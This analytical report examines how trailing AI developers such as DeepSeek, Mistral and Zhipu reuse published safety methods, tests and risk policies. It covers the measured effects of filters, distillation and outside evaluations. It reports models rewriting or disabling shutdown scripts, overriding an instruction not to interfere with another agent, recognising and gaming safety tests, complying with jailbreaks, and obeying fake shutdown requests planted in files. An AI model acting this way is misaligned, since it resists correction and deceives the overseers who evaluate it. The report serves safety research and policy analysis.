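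Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, is more informative about borrowing because its developers describe the data. The user supplies a piece of content and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it promotes violence. The model computes a number z for each of the two possible answers, and the safety score is

e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

A score above 0.5 counts as a yes.

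Calvi and colleagues trained the model on 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million came from open-source text datasets. There are fewer distinct texts than examples, since the same text can appear with several questions. Mistral got the open-source texts free but had to make their labels compatible. Some datasets label content as safe or unsafe, while others use long lists of categories, so the team designed a separate conversion process for each dataset. It also used an open language model to find and remove mislabeled examples.

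The team then measured the effect of the public data alone. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a classifier catches more violations and falls when it raises more false alarms. On policies that Mistral had designed to differ from those in the training data, the original model scored 0 because it never flagged anything. Training on public data raised the score to 61. Adding Mistral-generated examples, in which a text breaks one rule but not a closely related one, raised it to 84, and merging several versions of the model raised it to 89. On an established test from Nvidia, however, the version trained only on public data scored 88.5 and the finished one 88.0.

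Free data was therefore enough for familiar kinds of harm, and Mistral's own work helped mainly with unfamiliar policies. Mistral used a large amount of free data and still added its own effort, as the eager follower does in both versions of the economic model.

DeepSeek built the filter for its official R1 service from simpler parts. After each turn of a conversation, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven written safety standards on matters such as local law, extremism, privacy and dangerous medical advice. V3 explains its assessment and gives the number of any standard the answer breaks, and the service can then withdraw the answer. V3 doesn't review harmful requests that contain none of the keywords.

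In DeepSeek's own tests on 1,120 questions, the filter reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, while refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers, which is a documented use of a leading lab's technology for safety work, although GPT-4o is a commercial product and not published research.

DeepSeek's filter works much like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also applies a written policy and reasons before giving a verdict. DeepSeek can't have copied gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI released it in October 2025, a month after DeepSeek described its own system. But OpenAI had written in 2023 about using GPT-4 to apply written content policies. DeepSeek may have got the idea from that work or thought of it independently, and the similarity between the two systems isn't enough to tell which.

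Outsiders know this much about R1's safety partly because DeepSeek submitted the model to peer review at *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company added details about training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. Other trailing developers may use published safety research just as heavily without outsiders knowing.

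### Whether safe behaviour survives distillation

Distillation might let a trailing developer skip the training methods and copy the behaviour they produce. If a stronger model refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one trains on those refusals, the weaker model should learn to refuse too.

What the student learns depends on what the developer asks the teacher. A developer who collects solutions to programming problems will get few refusals. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's roughly 800,000 training examples to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, and three-quarters of those examples were mathematics and code. The choice of teacher also matters, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found that larger teachers showed stronger safety on the training data. The paper also attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, which a developer still has to supply when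 copying a teacher's answers.

Reflection's results show that safe behaviour can carry over well when a developer tries to transfer it. The company trained one teacher for capabilities and another for safety, then distilled both into the final Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning had made the safety teacher 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. Distillation partly reversed both changes, leaving the final model 4.4% worse than the safety teacher at refusing harmful requests and 9.9% better at answering harmless ones. The final model kept most of the teacher's caution but lost roughly half the improvement in refusals from reinforcement learning.

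Reflection had advantages that a company copying a rival would lack. It designed the teacher for this purpose and started the safety teacher from the same pretrained model it used for Beam. A company copying a rival sees only the text of the rival's answers.

DeepSeek's 2025 results are less encouraging. Although DeepSeek trained R1 on part of V3's training data, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the company's test questions without the filter, compared with 17.6% for V3. With jailbreak prompts added, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek also trained R1 heavily on reasoning, which may have weakened its refusals or made its harmful answers more complete, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. It still shows that a model trained on some of another model's data can be much easier to misuse.

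Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models without permission, and DeepSeek has also faced claims that it distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied the claims about OpenAI in its peer-reviewed paper, tech360.tv reported. In statements collected by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek says that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the final phase of pretraining, but that some of the web pages it gathered contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Its base model may have learned from these answers indirectly. Such pages presumably contain some refusals, so a little of OpenAI's safety training could have reached DeepSeek without either company intending it.

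Even if the accusations are true, they do not show that trailing developers free-ride on published safety research. The alleged copying uses the answers of the leaders' models. The leaders sell access to these answers but forbid customers to train competing models on them. Withholding safety papers would not prevent this copying, and the leaders could block it while continuing to publish.

### Borrowing from followers and universities

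Some of what followers use came from outside the three leading developers. Stanford researchers devised direct preference optimisation. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* explains that this method trains a model directly on people's choices between answers, so it needs no separate reward model. Llama Guard comes from Meta. Calvi and colleagues used 16 test sets for Shieldstral, and only one, a moderation dataset from OpenAI, came from a leader. Most of the others came from universities, non-profit groups and companies such as Nvidia and Alibaba.

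A single tool can also combine work from several organizations. *TRACE* lists HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements from Anthropic, among the training data for the first three versions of Llama Guard. A non-profit institute built the WildGuard classifier on an open model from Mistral. By releasing that model's weights, Mistral, a trailing developer, contributed to safety research that other developers can use.

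Trailing developers also publish safety tools. Mistral lets anyone use and modify its safety model Shieldstral, which runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Shieldstral matches the average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on text safety tests, 84.9, with about a seventh as many parameters, but scores lower on unfamiliar policies, 91.3 to 94.1. DeepSeek has published the full prompt that its R1 filter sends to V3 and recommends that other companies serving R1 build a similar filter. Reflection plans to release its safety evaluations.

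These contributions may be small compared with what the leaders publish, but they limit what a leader could achieve by withholding its research. A follower could still download WildGuard, train on the public datasets behind Shieldstral, and use every method the leaders have already described. The contributions don't show that followers spend enough on safety.

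## Tests and risk policies that trailing developers adopt

After training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer needs tests to check whether the training worked and a risk policy to decide what to do if it didn't. Trailing developers can copy both from public documents. Adopting a copied policy costs almost nothing until the developer has to follow it, but a copied test still costs money to run on each new model.

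### How a developer reuses a test

A published safety test usually includes a set of tasks, software that runs a model on them, a rule for scoring the answers, and scores for other models. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a simple example, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but not dangerous in itself. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released WMDP with academic partners in 2024.

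An evaluator can run tests with Inspect, AISI's free testing program, by giving it a dataset, a "solver" and a "scorer". For a WMDP question, the solver shows the model four options and asks for a letter, and the scorer checks that letter against the correct answer. For a hacking exercise, the solver lets the model type commands on a practice computer, and the scorer checks for a secret string that the model could find only by breaking in. To test another model, the evaluator changes only the model's name.

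The last step is to compare the result with published scores. Suppose a model answers 70% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 1.3 percentage points. A rival's published score of 80% is clearly better, while 71% is not. Hacking tests have far fewer tasks. CyBench, which researchers mostly at Stanford released in 2024, has 40, and for a model that solves half of them the standard error is about 8 points. The comparison also fails if one evaluator allowed the model more attempts or more computation than the other did.

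Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, replaces the fixed questions with a conversation. The evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company that uses it. One AI model, the auditor, plays the users and invents the emails and files that the tested model sees. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic supplied 111 of these descriptions, so a small developer could start right away, though it would have to pay to run three models instead of one.

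Some trailing developers have documented using these tests. xAI, whose Grok models trail the three leaders' models, reported WMDP and CyBench scores for Grok 4 in 2025. More often, the documented uses are by outside evaluators. CAISI used part of Inspect to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Anthropic included Moonshot's Kimi K2 when it first tried out Petri.

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does similar work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, eight of them from six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. The researchers used CyBench to measure how much a model might help a human hacker. The models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake.

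The laboratory expanded PACEbench, its own test of attacks that a model carries out alone, to 32 simulated environments. It also tested defences, including a training method that cut the shift in models' opinions under manipulation by up to 62%. Liu and colleagues describe AI safety as "a global public good". Their laboratory built on a free American test, much as Mistral built on public data for Shieldstral. But the laboratory paid for this work, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese developers themselves spend on such work.

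Of the tools described here, only Petri came from a leading lab. A government institute made Inspect, and non-profit and university researchers did much of the work on WMDP and CyBench. As with filters, leading labs could therefore withhold only some of such tools, though probably the newest ones.

### Where public tests fail

Test questions and answers on the public internet can end up in a model's training data. The model may then repeat the answers without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI checked for this by writing new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular public set. Several families of models, including Mistral's, did noticeably worse on the new problems.

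A leaked safety test can overstate or understate a model's risk, depending on what the test measures. If WMDP's answers leak, a model may look more knowledgeable about weapons than it is, and its developer may take unnecessary precautions. If the prompts from a refusal test leak, the developer may train the model to refuse those specific prompts, which makes it look safer than it is.

A developer can also lower a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge without removing much of the danger. The WMDP team released its test questions together with a method for making a model "unlearn" such knowledge. Other researchers later found that a little retraining, even on unrelated text, brought much of it back. This matters most for models with open weights, which anyone can retrain.

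Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports measurements by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that ran a test developed by Anthropic on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The test puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation to see whether it misbehaves. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 80% for awareness. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

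Some simple arithmetic shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share m of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of

m(1 − a).

If m is 10%, a model that never recognises the test scores 10%, while a model that recognises it 80% of the time scores 2%. An evaluator would conclude that the first model is five times as bad, although the two would behave identically in real use. If the first model's successor recognises 70% of tests, its score drops to 3%, and its developer can report a large safety improvement even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't improved.

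The formula is only rough, since a model that treats a scenario as fictional may instead follow the plot and look worse than it is. But it suggests that pre-2026 comparisons of Chinese and American models may have made the American ones look better than they were on this kind of test.

Neo Research attributes the increase mainly to a general rise in the models' capabilities. Publication may also have contributed, because once a scenario is famous, every developer's next models are trained on articles and research papers about it. A published test is a public good, but it becomes less useful as people discuss it, and somebody then has to pay for a replacement.

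A test stays useful longer if it is kept private, as CAISI does with PortBench. But a trailing developer then can't run it during training, when the results would help most, and has to wait for an outside evaluator to report a score.

### How risk policies spread

Anthropic published the first major risk policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and set out what protections Anthropic would need before it trained or released a model at each level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In all three, the company promises to take certain measures before going ahead if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

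Days after Google DeepMind's publication, governments made this practice an international pledge. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each agreed to state what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Mistral and Zhipu signed, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. At least twelve developers have published frameworks since the summit, but neither Mistral nor Zhipu did so by the deadline, even though the leaders' policies were available to copy.

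In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published their own framework, which any developer could adopt. It distinguishes red lines, which a developer must not cross, from yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the news site Guancha (观察者网), the second version sets five kinds of red line across four areas of risk.

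The framework describes each risk by the capability that makes the harm possible, the model's deployment environment and the source of the threat. For example, an assessor might consider a model that can correct mistakes in growing a virus (the capability), that anyone can download anonymously (the environment), and that a small group with some laboratory training wants to misuse (the source). The same capability would be much less dangerous if only approved scientists could use it, through a monitored service. A company that adopts the framework doesn't have to work out its own categories, but it still has to judge where its model falls.

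### What Mistral has promised

Mistral took on more detailed obligations in July 2025, when it agreed to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. That month, its chief executive also joined other business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code too. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August.

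The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A signatory with such a model commits to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. It must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also report to the EU's AI Office on each model.

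A signatory to the code has to publish only a summary of its framework and reports, and only where publication helps to manage the risk. The AI Office can therefore see more of what Mistral has committed to than the public can. Unlike the Seoul pledge, though, the code lets a regulator ask Mistral for its framework.

### DeepSeek's policy

In an earlier description of its technology, DeepSeek stated that it made all its model weights public under the MIT License, which lets users do almost anything with them. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a policy that would allow it to withhold some weights.

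DeepSeek's policy may not be in force. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency page, although other people had saved copies. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published later, presents the policy as current and doesn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or it may be correcting the file. Either way, the policy shows which commitments a trailing developer considered making.

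DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU code covers the same risks plus radiological and nuclear weapons, so DeepSeek may have written its list with European regulators in mind. It explicitly bases its red lines on the second version of the Chinese framework.

For each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the danger to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the distinction between capability and tendency matters because a model that can deceive people may have no inclination to. Tests of tendency are also the most vulnerable to test awareness, since a model that recognises the test may hide its inclination.

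DeepSeek assesses its website and API (which lets other companies' software use its models) separately from the release of weights. A model that passes for the website can still fail for download, because DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers and don't come with the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without those filters.

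This rule is sensible, and leading labs that only sell access to their models have less need of such a rule. But it doesn't cover retraining, which can remove a model's refusals. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made a copy as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking by retraining it, then tested that copy. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no equivalent step.

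The results put the model in one of three tiers, based on how it compares with models from DeepSeek and other companies.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protections, tests without filters, committee approval |
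| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, committee approval |

程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for L2 models, DeepSeek should prefer protections that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and should consider releasing the model in stages. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

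DeepSeek's new ethics committee must approve the release of weights in the upper two tiers. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be organizationally independent of those who manage its release. That helps, but the employees on the committee still work for a company that wants to release its models.

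DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, which describes a model and its limitations, with every release. The card must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. Concordia had already published a commissioned evaluation of V4 Pro on 25 November. But the policy contains no numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis behind a safety margin. For a model in the top tier, the written record stays inside the company, so outsiders would have to take it on trust.

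### A model in two tiers

DeepSeek assigns a tier for each risk area separately, so one model can be in different tiers for different risks. In an invented example, a candidate model solves 18 of 40 hacking tasks, while the strongest open-weight model solves 20 and the best closed model solves 32, so the candidate is L1 for cyberattacks. On a biology test it scores 74%, compared with 70% for the strongest open-weight model and 85% for the best closed model, so it is L2 for chemical and biological risks.

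DeepSeek can't release the model's hacking ability without its biological knowledge, because both are in the same weights. It would have to meet the L2 conditions before releasing those weights. It would run the red-line analysis for biology, strengthen the protections there and take the result to the committee. It could also try to remove the biological knowledge until the score fell below 70% and the model became L1 in both areas. This would be a real improvement only if a little retraining couldn't restore the knowledge. Alibaba and Tencent have said they will similarly reduce hacking ability in their advanced models to make open release safer.

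The hacking result is also less reliable than it looks. If the candidate had solved three more tasks, it would have scored above the open-weight model and been placed in L2. The test has only 40 tasks, so a different selection could easily have produced that result, and the tier may depend on which public test DeepSeek uses.

L2 will probably be the normal tier for DeepSeek's main models. The company already makes some of the strongest open-weight models, and a successor that improves on them will usually match or exceed the best available in at least one area. L3 should be rarer while DeepSeek remains months behind the leading labs. If it catches up, the restriction on open release will begin to apply just as its model becomes valuable enough to sell exclusively, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek is withholding the model out of caution or commercial interest.

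### When rivals set the baseline

A developer that compares its model with rivals doesn't have to decide how much capability is too much, which nobody knows how to do precisely. A good argument for this approach is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download one that is better at planning cyberattacks.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it. In the biology example, the open-weight baseline was 70%. Once DeepSeek has released its 74% model, the baseline is 74%, and a model that scores 73% is L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis it would have needed before the release. A second company with the same policy could then release a 78% model after an L2 review, and a third could follow at 82%. Each company could truthfully report that it had added only four points to what was already available, but together they would have added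 twelve, and released weights cannot be recalled.

A company without any policy can raise the baseline faster. If it released a model at 84% with no review, everyone else's models up to that level would drop into L1. Under the weakest-link rule, the least careful developer already determines how much help an attacker can get, and it would then also determine how carefully other developers have to review their models.

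Developers already compare their releases with models that others have released. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and defended its release partly on the grounds that it added little to the dangerous biological capability already available. If DeepSeek made the same comparison for its own models, it would now have to include gpt-oss. OpenAI's risk policy also allows it to relax some requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is available for anyone to download.

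The upper boundary also moves, so an unchanged DeepSeek model can drop from L3 to L2 when a leader makes a stronger closed model available. When leaders slow down, the reverse can happen. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. A longer pause would let followers reach L3 sooner, and those with DeepSeek's policy would then face stricter conditions.

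DeepSeek's policy has two defences against a rising baseline. Its red lines are supposed to depend on the harm a model could do, not on what rivals have released. According to 程, its risk estimates must also record both the model's cumulative contribution and its marginal one, so they should show the twelve points as well as the four. But a model in L1 doesn't need a red-line analysis, so the stronger defence is missing where the baseline has risen. DeepSeek could close much of this gap by treating a model as L1 only if somebody had done a red-line analysis of the stronger model it is compared with. It could use another developer's analysis if that developer had published it.

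## What copying leaves undone

A developer can copy a training method, a filter, a test and a risk policy and still have an unsafe model. Publications explain how a safeguard works in general, but someone still has to fit it to a particular model, check the result, and keep it working as the model and its users change.

### Fitting a published method to a model

Filters are the easiest safeguards to copy, but even they need adjusting. Suppose a trailing developer downloads a classifier that scores how dangerous each message is. The developer's chatbot receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer must choose a threshold score above which messages are blocked. With a low threshold, the classifier might catch 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of the others. It would block 950 harmful messages and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the blocked messages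 would be harmless. With a higher threshold, it might catch 70% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 0.2% of the others, blocking 700 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones.

The better choice depends on how much damage the extra 250 harmful messages would do and how many customers the false alarms would drive away. The company that published the classifier can't know either for someone else's chatbot. The developer also has to measure its own error rates by having people label a sample of its traffic.

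Publishers hold back some data, often for good reasons. Detailed questions about growing a pathogen are hazardous in themselves, and a test loses value once developers train on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) relies on three private safety tests: 30 malicious hacking requests, a set of sensitive biology questions, and HijackEval, which checks whether an attacker can take control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Other developers can read the descriptions and the scores but would have to write their own questions.

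Even when everything is public, running a test properly takes experience. CAISI got mathematics scores 5–10% lower when it left out a prompt supplied by Z.ai. On SWE-bench Verified, it tends to get lower scores than other evaluators, probably because its prompts, supporting software and limits on computation differ from theirs. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's own results on two tests. These are capability tests, but a safety test can go wrong in the same ways, and a team that has never run one may not notice. A developer has to hire people with this experience, which is part of absorptive capacity.

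Testing is also getting more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that bigger tests use ever more computing power, and that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said he would have to buy the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

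### Repeating the work for every model

Suppose a safeguard costs R to invent and M to fit and test on each model. A developer that releases n models a year pays R + nM if it invents the safeguard itself, and nM if it copies it. With R = 10 and M = 3, copying saves 77% of the cost for a developer that releases one model a year, but only 40% for one that releases five. Trailing developers release models quickly. DeepSeek released one version of V4 Pro in April 2026, another in August, and V4.1 Flash in October.

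A developer can't safely skip the retesting, since even a single model may behave well on one kind of task and badly on another. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents stop working when told to. The researchers inserted a shutdown instruction into recordings of agents doing programming and other computing tasks, then looked at what the model did next. With 150 tasks, six wordings and ten positions in each recording, they collected 9,000 responses per model. Alibaba's small open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 0.9% of the time on one set of tasks and 11.7% on another. A developer that had run only the first set would have thought its model almost always stopped. Biyani and colleagues have released their code, so other developers can skip the design work, but they still have to collect 9,000 responses for each new model.

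Companies that build a model into a larger system have to do additional testing with data from the intended use, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, a reference page for users of Mistral Medium 3.5.

### After release

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, hosts a safety framework with headings for evaluation teams, their resources, monitoring after release, and updates to earlier reports. Another developer could copy those headings in minutes but would need permanent staff to do the work they describe.

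The amount of material to monitor can be very large. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens through a single platform, OpenRouter, in the week after its release. At one cent per million tokens, running a classifier on all of that would cost $336,000. Even if DeepSeek paid, it couldn't monitor everything, because other companies host its models on their own servers.

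When a developer releases open weights, the release doesn't include its guardrails. Mistral AI offers its Shieldstral filter as a separate download, so someone who runs a Mistral chat model at home has no filter unless they add one. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test based on laws and official guidelines, shows how much protection filters can provide. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores of 1.00 on it, but only because filters in the companies' APIs blocked the prompts before they reached the models, so the scores don't measure how the models would have answered.

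A trailing developer can put filters like the leaders' on its own website, but it can't build them into weights that other people run on private servers. Developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release their model weights openly, which limits how much the leaders' published safety research can protect the public from misuse of those models.

### Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2026 the Beijing organization Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an 84-page assessment of the August version of DeepSeek's main model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. This account of the terms comes from Concordia, since DeepSeek did not respond when the South China Morning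 Post asked for comment (Stan, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, 2026). An evaluator that wants more commissions has some reason to be lenient with a client, but several of the findings are unflattering.

The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

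V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and may help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It has extensive chemistry knowledge, though less than the strongest models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It has also become much less likely to try to persuade people on harmful topics, but is still more likely to do so than the other models.

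On loss of control, Concordia AI found that V4 Pro has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and 12% with them, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off.

The model did worst when testers adapted their attacks on its safeguards as they went. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails added 18.2 to 47.3 points under attack, with the largest gain in biology. Since even that gain is smaller than the largest fall, the model must have stayed well below its normal score in at least one area with guardrails on. Stan mentions an earlier stress test by the American research group FAR.AI, which also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

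These weaknesses remained even though Concordia AI judged the August version substantially safer than the April one. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek evidently did a good deal of safety work in those four months, whether or not it borrowed the methods.

The shutdown figures may be misleading, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised that it was in a test. This happened on two well-known public tests, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and Concordia advises caution with the results. A model that recognises a test may behave either better or worse than usual, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. The model also showed some tendency to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, although few shortcuts were available. Concordia tested the model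 only through an API, so its results don't cover what someone could do by retraining the weights.

### Other tests of trailing developers' models

Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without any money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere. Fangcun also found that the model was safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including blackmail scenarios, and that it often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

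The 39% is close to Concordia's 40%, but the two groups tested different models, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The drop to 2% is more informative. One sentence of instructions nearly eliminated the problem, but a company that downloads a model benefits only if it knows to include that sentence.

Chinese models have done better in US government tests since 2025. In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common attack, while American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on American models. By July 2026, CAISI had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even under attack, and that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. GLM-5.2 withstood newly developed hijacking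 attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as American models.

GLM-5.2 nevertheless helped with all ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, where nobody had stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. UK AISI and CAISI report that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from attempting offensive hacking during their tests.

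CAISI tested the Chinese models as bare weights and the American ones with the filters that the public gets. This fairly represents what users encounter when they run the Chinese models privately, but it is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model. CAISI also has a political role. Its 2025 announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying the evaluation showed that American AI "dominates". Other testers, however, have found gaps in the same direction. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), for example, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and almost never against Claude models.

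Trailing developers' models also differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares K2-Horizon with three other models on 194 harmful requests to agents. GLM-5.2 fully refused 72% of them, Kimi K3 70%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59% and K2-Horizon 58%. All four developers could read the same published research, so access to it can't explain the gap.

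Evidence on Mistral is thinner. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, where a higher score means a safer model, Mistral Large scored 0.17, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.52 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, all without API filters. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that attacks succeeded in 41% of trials on Mistral's Pixtral Large, compared with 62% for its predecessor, 15% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pixtral Large is about a year older than the two rival models, which may explain part of the difference. Neither test measured the effect of the filters that Mistral sells and gives away, and customers who use its models without them are much less protected.

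### Where the leaders' models fail

The leading labs' models also fail some of these tests. In one experiment, Biyani and colleagues gave agents a way to check whether a shutdown request came from their real operator. In a second, the agents had no way to check. In a third, a fake request was hidden in a file or query result that the agent would read while working, and the correct response was to keep working. The table shows results on one set of computing tasks.

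| Model | Developer | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
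| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With the check available, the leading labs' models stopped almost every time, and the Chinese models stopped less reliably. Without it, Anthropic's model had a failure rate more than three times that of DeepSeek's. Google's model usually stopped when it should have, but it also obeyed most of the fake requests to stop, so an attacker could easily interrupt its work. Only DeepSeek's model did fairly well at both obeying genuine requests and ignoring fake ones.

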